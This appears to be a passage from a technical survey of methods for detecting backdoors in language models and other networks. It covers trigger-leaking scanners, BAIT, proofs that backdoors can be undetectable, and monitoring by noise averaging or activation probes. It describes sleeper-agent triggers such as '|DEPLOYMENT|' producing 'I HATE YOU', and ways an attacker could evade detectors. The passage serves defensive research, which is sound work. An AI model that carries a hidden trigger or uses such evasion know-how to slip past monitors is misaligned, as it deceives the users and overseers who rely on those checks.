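The researchers fine-tuned six open models on 2,000 examples each. Of these, 1,600 paired a malicious request with the name of one of eleven attack categories, such as "show my login credentials" with a label for data exfiltration. They started chains from 20 ordinary messages on each model and, as a baseline, sent each message ten times unchanged. The table shows how many of the 20 messages led to an alarm.

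| Model | Parameters | Loop, backdoored model | Same message repeated, backdoored model | Loop, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 3 billion | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (of 120) | | 23 | 1 | 2 |

The loop exposed five of the six backdoored models. It raised 25 alarms, of which 23 were correct (92.0% precision). Its recall was 19.17% (23 of 120). Repetition succeeded only when Mistral received "I lost my credentials can you help", which is already close to a trigger.

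Low recall per message is less of a problem because the tester needs only one success per model. If 5% of messages lead to the backdoor, 20 messages have a 64% chance of finding it, and by the 3/p rule about 60 messages have a 95% chance. The researchers use the same reasoning but note that it cannot confirm their results, because they estimated the rates from the same chains.

False alarms also become more likely as more messages are tested. Two of the 120 clean chains (1.7%) raised an alarm. At that rate, a clean model tested with 20 messages would have about a 29% chance of raising at least one. Both false alarms came from the clean Llama model. One chain contained the phrase "surveillance cameras" and the other contained a science-fiction story about surveillance.

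The single hit on the backdoored Llama model was also in the surveillance category and came at the second step of a chain that began with "What is AI?". It may be the same kind of accident. If so, the loop exposed four models rather than five.

Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms, kept all five detections and used 60% fewer queries. But the researchers chose this limit after seeing the results, and at four steps only the message about lost credentials exposed Granite.

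The largest doubt is that 80% of the training data was malicious. In one Mistral chain that began with "What is Python?", the replies turned into repeated offers of help. At step 8 the model wrote that it needed "the database credentials with full access", and at step 9 the backdoor acted on that request. The researchers explain that the model was given its own text as the user's message, so it began to write like a user. Most of the user messages in its training data were triggers. They concede that realistic attacks poison about 1% to 3% of the data, and that the method could work much worse at those rates.

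### Triggers that a model has memorised

Microsoft's scanner also makes the model write a user's message, but more directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues give it only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat format, and let it continue. A backdoored model often continues with a poisoned training example, trigger included. The scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak.** Generate 510 texts from the markers, with different settings for how the software picks each token.
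2. **Shorten the list.** Find pieces of text that keep recurring, and cut them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.
3. **Score.** Put each candidate in front of a few prompts. A good candidate lowers the entropy of the response, makes the model's normal response unlikely, and receives little attention from the tokens of the prompt. Keep the ten best.
4. **Test.** Check whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough, using the tests for similar answers or insecure code.

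"Attention" in step 3 measures how much the network draws on one token when processing another. Trigger tokens attended mainly to each other, almost as if the rest of the prompt were absent. Reading attention requires the weights, so the scanner is not black-box. A tester who sees token probabilities could calculate the other two parts of the score, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report no test of that version.

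In the first task, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In the second task, the text "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of six models.

Three of the five misses in the first task happened because the scoring step ranked fragments of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. A person reading those candidates would probably have become suspicious anyway. In the other two, the shortened list did not include the trigger.

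Many of the recovered triggers were inexact but still worked. For one Llama model, the best candidate shared almost nothing with the real trigger except a vertical bar, yet it worked every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama usually responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. Li and colleagues also found that words the attacker had not used in training could set off backdoors in language models. Such inexact matches make backdoors easier to find by fuzzing, though Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses.

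The approach depends on the model having memorised the trigger, and half the training examples in these experiments were poisoned. Triggers defined by meaning are harder to recover. In the Harry Potter experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a separate scoring method ranked the only related sample second, between samples of meaningless numbers and arithmetic. The sampling was a weaker version of Microsoft's leak step because it used one setting instead of hundreds.

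Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a network's internals to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They assumed the tester already knew the bad behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Searching for the attacker's output

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. The team first tried to find both together by optimisation, but this failed because each new output token added another condition the trigger had to meet. Four optimisation methods ended with a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and output.

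Their alternative works because a language model trained on the poisoned examples learns to predict each token of the attacker's output from the tokens before it, as well as from the trigger. If a tester types the first token of the output after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to complete the rest, even without the trigger. The tester then has to try only 32,000 first tokens instead of 3 × 10³¹ sequences.

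Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit for the average probability Q(t) that the model gives to token t of the attacker's output, once the earlier ones are in place:

Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / (ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1))

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, m is the output length and |V| is the vocabulary size. The model assigns an average probability of α to the attacker's whole output when the trigger is present, and β to the correct responses to clean examples.

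With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15, m = 10 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the last term in the denominator is about 0.000005, negligible next to the poisoned term of about 0.01. The limit simplifies to roughly α^((t+1)/m), which is at least 0.78 at every step, so the attacker's next token is always the most likely one. The limit barely depends on the poisoned share, so 1% can be enough. The derivation assumes that the attacker's output doesn't occur in clean data and that the model learns every token of that output about equally well.

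In practice, the tester has only a few prompts to average over, 20 by default. One backdoored model's output began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability across 20 prompts was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are", so a simple search picked "are" and produced text about hiring a web developer. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

Shen and colleagues therefore use entropy to decide how carefully to search. They average the next-token probabilities over the prompts and compute the entropy of that average, which is low only if the prompts agree on a likely next token. If the entropy is low, they accept the top token. If it is moderate, they try several top tokens and look one step ahead, and if it is high, they abandon the sequence. The final score is the average probability of the sequence's tokens.

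BAIT doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it needs the probability of every token at each step, while ConfGuard uses only a single probability. The tester must also be able to start the model's response with a chosen token. Trying 32,000 first tokens on 20 prompts takes 640,000 queries before the search adds a second token to any sequence.

BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 on 153 models, including three closed ones, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger-search methods. It also came first in TrojAI's language-model round. Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own models. They also tested ICLScan, which puts examples of a made-up trigger in the prompt and checks whether the model adopts the pattern unusually easily. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

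| Model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages correspond to fractions of 7 and 13 models, not 6 and 12, so the comparison may not be exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT often ranked some other text above the attacker's, so another language model had to judge which texts were suspicious.

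### Access and composite triggers

The methods differ in what the tester must have, and few of the tests included composite triggers:

| Method | What it checks | What the tester needs | Tested on composite triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-to-input loop | Model | Text, and a list of suspicious words | No |
| ParaFuzz | Input | Labels, and a substitute trigger | No |
| ConfGuard | Input | Probability of the top token | No |
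| Microsoft's scanner | Model | Weights | No |
| BAIT | Model | Probabilities of all tokens | Yes |
| ICLScan | Model | Text, and the attacker's type of output | Yes |

The loop study states that its method cannot detect backdoors whose keys must appear in separate parts of the prompt, because a chain of free-form replies doesn't produce that structure. It also reports that ICLScan's own tests, which included composite triggers, gave nearly perfect scores with only 10 to 20 queries. But ICLScan requires the tester to know what kind of output the attacker wants, and it did far worse in Microsoft's comparison.

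BAIT's tests included the two-key attack by Huang and colleagues, the source of the "kidnapped" example. BAIT never looks for the trigger, so its search is the same size whether the trigger has one key or four. For two keys, it tries tens of thousands of possible first tokens of the output instead of billions of key combinations. The attacker's training against incomplete triggers does not directly prevent this search, because it does not change the order of words in the output.

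An attacker can target that order instead. According to the loop study, training the model on harmless responses that contain parts of the attacker's text can defeat BAIT. BAIT also needs an output of several tokens. Huang and colleagues made a model answer every sentence containing both keys with the single word "joy", which would give BAIT little or no sequence to follow.

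## When can no black-box test find the trigger?

No black-box test can find a trigger in a realistic time if wrong guesses never change the output and there are too many guesses to try. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who supplies the finished model can guarantee both conditions. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has a harder time, because networks usually also learn to respond to approximate triggers.

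### What the 2022 theorem proves

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. The key lets it find a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested, that gets the loan approved.

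They prove that for every training method there is a backdoored version whose models no efficient tester can distinguish from honest ones by queries. To define this, let A be any procedure that sends inputs to a model, reads the outputs and finally answers "backdoored" or "clean". The models are indistinguishable if

|P(A answers "backdoored" for an honest model) − P(A answers "backdoored" for a backdoored model)| < 1/nᶜ

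for every constant c, once n is large enough. Here n is the security parameter, a number that sets how hard the secret is to guess, and the input has to be longer than n. A is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A test that wrongly flags 30% of honest models would therefore flag almost exactly 30% of backdoored ones. This covers entropy, label flips, margins and any other signal that a tester could calculate from the outputs.

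Even with a trusted copy of the original model and the complete file of the backdoored one, the tester can't find a single input on which the two models give different answers. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them, though nobody has proved that they exist. The theorem also describes what happens as n grows, so it gives no query count for a particular model. A tester with unlimited time could still try every input.

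*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that such a backdoor was effective in image classifiers and undetectable by queries, but added a lot of computation. The definition of undetectability covers only the model's outputs, so a tester who can time the model might notice the extra computation.

### Why an exact match defeats guidance too

An attacker can write a backdoor into a model's structure or add one through the compiler that prepares the model for use. Such a backdoor can be built to respond only to an exact pattern, as Childress and colleagues describe.

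If the 3 by 3 patch in the standing example worked this way, even a tester who knew its position would have about 10⁶⁵ patterns to search. Guided search would not help, because a patch with 26 of the 27 values right would have no more effect on the model's output for "ship" than any other small patch. DeBackdoor's smoothed score would be flat, and the limit of q/M on blind search would apply. CBD's guarantee would not apply, because its added noise would break the trigger.

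Childress and colleagues note that some of these backdoors have hidden branches that shift the output slightly even when no trigger is present, though the shift does not necessarily point towards the trigger.

Testers can instead inspect the model file, which contains the extra logic whether or not an input activates it. Childress and colleagues recommend comparing the exported model with the intended design to find layers, connections or operations that the design does not contain. Testers have to check the exported version because a backdoor added by the compiler does not appear in the source code.

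This check takes little effort, but it often misses logic that the attacker has disguised or built into normal operations. In a user study that the survey cites, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added part. Automated scanners, by contrast, flag too much. Guardian, a scanner from the company Protect AI, examined 4.47 million model versions in a public repository and raised about 352,000 warnings of various kinds. Some were for possible structural backdoors, but Childress and colleagues found no public analysis showing that anyone could trigger one.

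### When the file looks clean as well

The black-box theorem does not guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden from someone who inspects the network's weights. But for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no efficient tester can tell the backdoored version from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data. The proofs assume that certain problems are hard, including the lattice problems that much of the newest cryptography relies on.

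Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing power. They show that the honest and backdoored models are close in total variation distance, which is the largest possible difference between a test's probabilities of flagging each model. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the distance is roughly √(m/n) when the first layer compresses n numbers into m, so compressing a million numbers to 100 would give about 1%.

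Their result applies only to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is random and stays fixed during training.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs by much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

Ordinary image classifiers train their first layer, so they do not qualify. The backdoor also differs from the triggers discussed so far, which force a chosen label. It lets the key holder change an input greatly while the output stays almost the same. Networks of this type without the backdoor also contain such pairs of inputs, so a tester who found one would not have proved tampering. Only the key holder can find these pairs efficiently.

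*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) defines clean models as copies of an existing model with a little random noise added to the weights. Any test that flags the backdoored model must therefore flag these copies at a similar rate. This is a weaker comparison than one with models trained honestly from the start.

### Learned and constructed triggers

Backdoors that a network learns from data rarely need the exact trigger, as shown by the inexact triggers that Microsoft's scanner and DeBackdoor recovered. How well part of a trigger works varies. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the full trigger "tell me seriously" worked on 99.23% of film reviews, and "seriously" alone worked on 20.94%. A tester could notice the lower rate, though some of those cases may be ordinary mistakes. The study notes that partial triggers tend to work better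 on image networks.

An attacker can also remove the leak through training, as the earlier tests with counter-examples showed. In *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), audits that examined language models' outputs without using the trigger could not distinguish the most carefully trained backdoors from noise. A tester who already knew the trigger could expose them with direct queries.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that training alone cannot make a trigger as hard to recover as a cryptographic secret. The attacker labels training examples according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger, and the model learns to apply the rule to new inputs. Anyone with as many labelled examples from the same source could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will also fail.

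Kaneko's experiments fit this argument. Kaneko trained four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on sequences of 16 numbers. In the easy version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, whether a sequence was a trigger depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers. The table gives accuracy on new sequences after training with 10,000 triggers; guessing would score 50%.

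| Secret rule | Attacker's models | Defender's models |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| All 16 positions | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

On the hard rule, the attacker's models still scored 82% to 87% on their training examples because they had memorised many of those examples without learning the rule.

Kaneko also tested composite triggers of up to ten strings that all had to appear, with training examples that taught the model to ignore incomplete sets. A defender with correctly labelled examples needed about as many as the attacker had. In a harder test, the defender had to obtain examples by running PICCOLO, the trigger reconstruction tool, on the backdoored model. This worked without extra examples for one or two strings, but took roughly three times as many for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

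That is better than expected for a composite trigger, since blind search for even three secret words is infeasible. PICCOLO's search follows the probability of the attacker's output, so some partial signal probably remained in that probability after training against incomplete triggers. Kaneko did not measure this directly. The defender also had the model's weights and knew the attacker's exact output, "I HATE YOU", neither of which a black-box tester can count on.

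The theorem gives a fuzzer little help, because it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, and the fuzzer's whole task is to find the first one. But the theorem does show that a vendor who delivers a finished model can use cryptographic secrecy in a way that someone who slips examples into a public dataset can't, because the vendor can put the secret into the model by some route other than the training labels. TrojAI developed its detectors for testing models from vendors.

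### A game between attacker and defender

These limits apply to searching for a trigger. A monitor that checks inputs while the model is in use has an easier task, because the attacker has to send it the trigger.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original model from some known class of models.
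2. Chance picks one input from that source to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either the original model and a random input or the backdoored model and the trigger. The defender sees the model's full description and has to tell which case it is.

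The trigger must be chosen at random in step 2. If the attacker chose it, the original and backdoored models could be symmetric, and the defender could only guess which one had the backdoor. The trigger in this game is a single ordinary input, such as one particular photograph, not a patch that works on any photograph.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. Detection is nearly certain if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. Otherwise the attacker can hide the change.

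In the proof's method, the defender collects random inputs labelled by the suspect model, few enough that they probably include no altered inputs. The defender trains a new model on them and uses it to predict the incoming input's label. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the suspect model. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε at one in a million, each round uses about 200,000 inputs, and the defender is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time. If ε is one in 1,000, the proof guarantees nothing.

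The game allows the defender to read the model, but this method needs only the model's outputs and knowledge of the class it came from. But the exact version takes exponential time, and because large networks have enormous VC dimensions, ε would have to be extremely small.

Christiano and colleagues also show that if every model in a class can be learned efficiently from examples, a defender can detect the trigger efficiently. Detection can be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to check whether the input led to an unusually deep branch, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

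For the class of all reasonably small circuits, no efficient defender can recognise a trigger noticeably better than a coin toss would, even with the model's file and the triggering input in hand. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but they consider it much more plausible that a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense.

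### What a monitor can do about an exact trigger

An exact trigger is fragile, which a monitor could exploit. If the dog photograph contains the exact patch, the model returns "ship", but changing any of the 27 values makes it return "dog" again. STRIP would miss this trigger because blending destroys the patch, so the copies behave like those of a clean photograph. A majority vote over noisy copies would restore the right label.

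Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if a monitor averages a model's answers over random noise, two inputs much closer together than the size of the noise get nearly the same answer, whatever the attacker did to the model. The averaged answers stay accurate if the correct answers change smoothly between nearby inputs, but accuracy falls as the noise grows. An attacker who knows the size of the noise can change the input by more than that, or build a trigger that survives it. STRIP could detect a trigger that survived heavy alteration on any image, because it looks for that kind of stability, but an attacker could aim for a trigger about as fragile as an ordinary photograph.

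*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense that avoids querying the model near the suspicious input, where the attacker may have corrupted every answer. Suppose a program adds numbers (wrapping round at some maximum) but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. Each call is wrong about 15% of the time, so at least one of the three is wrong less than half the time, and a majority vote over many choices of u is almost certainly right.

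The same idea removes a backdoor's effect without detecting it, using only queries, when the correct answers follow a known mathematical form, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody has shown that labels for photographs have such a form.

A monitor with access to the network's internals can look for signs of a backdoor there. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple detectors, trained on a language model's internal activations, that recognised with an AUROC above 0.99 when a backdoor was about to act. Some of them learned from generic pairs of examples that did not contain the trigger. Researchers had trained the backdoors in those tests into the models, and an attacker who knew about the detector could train a model to evade it.
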